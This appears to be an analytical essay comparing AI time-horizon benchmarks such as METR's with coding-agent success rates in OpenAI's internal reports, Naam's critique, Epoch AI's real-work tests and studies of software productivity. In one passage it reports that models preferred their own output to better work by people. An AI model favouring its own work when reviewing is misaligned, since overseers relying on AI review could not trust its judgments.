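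METR gives three reasons why an eight-hour time horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs. First, someone who knows a project may work much faster than a contractor who doesn't. At the rates in METR's comparison of maintainers with contractors, a task that takes a contractor eight hours would take a maintainer between 27 and 96 minutes. Second, METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but the horizons differed in length, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. Third, most jobs involve dealing with other people and have goals that no program can score.

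METR has evidence that these differences matter. Models did worse on the messier tasks in its original study. In later research, they scored substantially lower when METR judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring. Code can pass every test and still be unfit to use, for example because nobody else could maintain it.

Human review can shorten a time horizon considerably. Suppose reviewers reject a fixed share q of the work that passes the tests. If p(t) is the chance of passing the tests on a task of length t, the chance of producing acceptable work is:

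accepted(t) = (1 − q) · p(t)

The model from the earlier example has a 50% horizon of 256 minutes and a β of 0.75. If reviewers reject 30% of the work that passes the tests, the model must pass 71% of the time to produce acceptable work half the time. It passes that often only on tasks of up to 110 minutes. It has no 80% horizon for acceptable work, because even on the shortest tasks at most 70% of its work is acceptable.

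### The tasks OpenAI's researchers delegate

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, examined how often coding agents succeeded at tasks from the company's own researchers. OpenAI published a second report, subtitled "The jagged frontier", in November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives its main results, which count only tasks that agents finished without human intervention.

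| Estimated human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These percentages cover only tasks that researchers chose to delegate. Researchers presumably keep many tasks that they expect an agent to fail. In the September report, high-level planning made up only a minimal share of the text that agents produced. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents complete 46% of "multi-hour research jobs" but doesn't mention that researchers chose which tasks to delegate.

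For that report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded, and left out uncertain cases. It updated the method for November. If the new figures also leave out uncertain cases, the true success rate could be quite different. For example, if a quarter of the two-to-four-hour tasks had uncertain outcomes, the rate for all of them could be between 35% and 60%.

The success rate also depends heavily on whether tasks that needed intervention count as successes. In the September data, counting only unaided successes would have cut the rate for four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months by more than half, because more than half of the successful ones involved at least one intervention. Which rate matters depends on whether someone wants to know how useful agents are as assistants or how well they work alone.

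OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise from 23% to 46% may not be due entirely to better agents. Success rates vary greatly between kinds of work. From August to mid-October, OpenAI estimated that agents succeeded without help 79% of the time when monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time when writing code to run models and serve them to users. If researchers delegated only these two tasks, and monitoring rose from 20% to 40% of the total, the overall success rate would rise from 36% to 47% even if the agents hadn't improved.

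Use for monitoring grew notably between January and August, which would tend to raise the success rate, but researchers also began to delegate more high-level tasks, which would tend to lower it. People outside OpenAI are also delegating longer tasks. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among individual users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the share who had requested at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) concludes that better models and better choices about what to delegate could both explain the improvement.

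An agent that fails more than half the time can still save a lot of work. If a task takes a researcher three hours and checking the agent's attempt takes 20 minutes, a 46% success rate reduces the expected time to just under two hours, even if the researcher redoes every failure from scratch. Delegating the task saves time as long as checking takes less than 83 minutes. This helps explain why, in a survey, the median OpenAI researcher would hypothetically have given up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the agents.

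### Naam's comparison

The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that data like OpenAI's contradict the best-known AI forecasts. Naam compares the time horizons that benchmarks imply with those from real work inside OpenAI and Google. The benchmark figures come from converting models' ECI scores into METR time horizons. At 80% success, the benchmark horizons for matching models are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For the original *AI 2027* scenario, the ratios are 111 and 114.

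Naam also estimates an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and nine minutes, respectively. The difference between the ratios of 33 and 133 doesn't show growth over time, because the first is for matching models and the second compares OpenAI's internal results with the best model anywhere. Naam's evidence that the gap is widening is that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predict.

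OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. We can apply METR's formula by treating the two groups of tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the geometric midpoints of their ranges. In October the odds of success were 0.85 for the shorter group and 0.54 for the longer one. The natural logarithms of these odds are −0.16 and −0.62, so each doubling of task length lowers the logarithm by 0.46. Extending this relationship to shorter tasks gives both horizons.

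| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The October estimate of 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12, so the very short 80% horizon seems plausible. It also seems to have grown very slowly, while the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, faster than METR's long-run trend of seven. The 80% figures are less certain because they require extending the fitted line to tasks at most about a tenth as long as those in the data. Agents succeeded more often at four-to-eight-hour tasks in October (35%) than at two-to-four-hour tasks in March (23%). This comparison doesn't depend on a fitted line, and it implies that task length at that level of success more than doubled in seven months, unless researchers had started delegating easier tasks.

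### Objections to the comparison

Naam responds to the objections that the ECI might not be the ideal measure, that Anthropic might be far ahead, and that some tasks might be impossible.

The first objection is partly right, because the conversion to time horizons is uncertain. An 80% horizon of 26.7 hours normally corresponds to a 50% horizon of more than 100 hours, and METR considered its measurements reliable only up to 16 hours, so the ratio of 133 depends on a long extrapolation. But the conversion can't explain most of the ratio of 33. A doubling of the horizon corresponds to about five ECI points, so the scores would have to be wrong by about 25 points, more than the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. METR's own test gave an early version of Claude Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of about 3.1 hours, which is already more than 15 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. Errors in the human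 times don't explain the ratio either. The systematic error that ErnestScribbler considered, a factor of 2.3, would reduce it from 33 to about 14.

If Anthropic was ahead, that could explain part of the ratio of 133, because the best model in September may have been one that OpenAI's researchers were not using. It wouldn't explain the ratio of 33 for matching models. Models with the same benchmark scores could still differ in how well they do real work, but Anthropic's data are hard to compare with OpenAI's. According to The Rundown AI, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, whereas OpenAI counts tasks that agents finish alone. The figure also relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Naam criticises Anthropic for publishing too little, and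 outsiders can't settle the question from METR's redacted assessment.

The third objection matters most at high success rates. Researchers may delegate tasks that nobody could complete as described, for example because the instructions are wrong or a necessary file is missing. The formula for human review also works here if q is the share of impossible tasks. The table again uses a β of 0.75.

| Share of impossible tasks | 80% horizon shrinks by a factor of | 50% horizon shrinks by a factor of |
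|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 15% | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| 19% | 16 | 1.6 |
| 19.5% | 30 | 1.6 |
| 20% | no 80% horizon | 1.6 |

If just under a fifth of the tasks were impossible, they alone could produce almost all of Naam's gap at 80% success. But they would barely affect the 50% horizon, where the gap is also large. Multiplying OpenAI's 12 minutes by 33 gives 6.6 hours, the 80% horizon that benchmarks imply for its models. METR's 50% horizons are usually four to six times as long as its 80% horizons, so the implied 50% horizon is 26 to 40 hours, or 12 to 18 times the 2.2 hours estimated from OpenAI's October data. A fixed share of impossible tasks therefore explains only a small part of the gap at 50%, although the share could be higher for long tasks than for short ones.

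An hour may also mean different things in the two sets of data. METR measures how long a task takes a person without context. If OpenAI's estimates describe a researcher who already knows the project, METR's comparison of contractors with maintainers suggests that a two-hour task at OpenAI could count as ten to 36 hours on METR's scale. The choice of unit, rather than agents being worse at real work, could then account for a factor of five to 18 out of the 33.

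Even if the ratio of 33 is correct, it doesn't correspond to a fixed difference in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than its two-minute tasks, and OpenAI's 12 minutes falls within that range. If real work followed the same pattern, going from 12 minutes to 30 would require little extra ability, and the remaining gap would be a factor of about 13.

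### A constant gap or a widening one

The gap's effect on forecasts depends less on its size than on whether it is growing. Let G be the current ratio between the test horizon and the real-work horizon, T_test the doubling time on tests, and T_work the doubling time on real work. After a time t, the ratio is:

gap(t) = G · 2^(t/T_test − t/T_work)

If the doubling times are equal, the exponent is zero and the gap stays at G. The growth rate is then the same for tests and real work, and real work reaches each level later by a fixed delay:

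delay = T_test · log₂(G)

A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so at 3.6 months per doubling the delay is only 18 months. That agrees fairly well with what happened. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a 50% horizon of 60 minutes, which suggests an 80% horizon of 10 to 15 minutes. OpenAI's agents reached about the same level on real work some 20 months later.

If the horizon on real work has a longer doubling time than the horizon on tests, the delay between them keeps growing. The next table starts from an 80% horizon of 6.6 hours on tests and 12 minutes on real work. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the test horizon reaches 40 hours, a working week, after nine months.

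| Doubling time on real work | Gap after two years | Wait for a 40-hour horizon on real work | Delay behind the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 33 times | 28 months | 18 months |
| 5 months | about 120 times | 38 months | 29 months |
| 7 months | about 310 times | 54 months | 44 months |
| 12 months | about 840 times | 92 months | 82 months |

All four cases start with the same gap today, so a forecaster can't tell them apart from a single comparison. A forecaster who accepts that the gap is constant can keep using METR's trend and add 18 months. But if the doubling time is 12 months, adding 18 months would give a forecast more than five years too early.

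The gap appears to be widening. In March, GPT-5.4, OpenAI's newest model with a METR result, had a 50% horizon of 5.7 hours, nearly seven times the 51 minutes estimated from OpenAI's data. If we take GPT-6 Astra's horizon as 40 hours, the ratio in October was about 18. A plausible cause is that, as Epoch AI notes, AI companies have deliberately targeted programming and mathematics, where automatic checking makes reinforcement learning easier. Skills that are hard to check may improve more slowly.

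However, the confidence interval for GPT-5.4 allows a ratio of anywhere from four to 15 in March, and the figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from different tasks. A curve fitted without allowing for impossible tasks would also understate growth at 80% success, because their effect would look like a weakness on short tasks. Naam has good reason to reject a direct reading of METR's chart as a forecast of real work. METR rejects it too, and a 33-fold difference is well within the several orders of magnitude it expects between kinds of task. The claim of much slower growth is based on a few months of data at one success rate, while the same company's 50% horizon seems to have doubled about every five months.

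### Work that needs judgment

A classifier could usually recognise the outcomes of OpenAI's tasks. Other work has no clear point of success, and Kinniment and colleagues included some of it in METR's November 2026 update. Newsroom America reports that one task was to design new evaluations of AI. METR's researchers scored the models' designs and judged none of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

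Models have still improved at the design task. METR rated newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. If a design can be above the bar but not useful, the bar is probably low. These ratings only rank models, so they can't give a doubling time. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

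According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI researchers described a similar weakness, criticising the agents' judgment and complaining about "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra's development, but said Codex had helped produce key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) tested six recent models on tasks from the organisation's own work. People graded the results against the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, and no model met it on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two models have roughly the same ECI score. Models with similar benchmark results can therefore differ considerably in how well they do real work. This result somewhat supports the idea that Anthropic is further ahead than benchmarks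 suggest, but tasks from one small research organisation can't establish it.

The models failed mostly for reasons other than task length. On research tasks they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to replace human review with AI review. They did better on more concrete work, and two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. The averages of 65% and 82% measure how close the work came to a standard, not the share of tasks the models completed. An employer who needs the full standard would still have to improve every piece of work.

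### From more code to more software

Even when AI does a task well, final output may grow much less than the amount of work done on that task. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match, so software use grew even less than releases did.

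One likely reason is that writing code is only part of producing software. Someone must also decide what to build, review it, test it with users and fix what they find. Suppose coding takes a share s of the total work, AI makes it k times as fast, and everything else takes as long as before. Output then rises by a factor of:

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

An increase of 180% means k is 2.8. At that value, releases rise by 30% if coding takes about 36% of the work. Doubling the speed of coding from there would raise releases to 42% above the original level, and doubling it again would raise them to 49%. Even if coding took no time, the increase could not exceed 56% unless the rest of the work also became faster.
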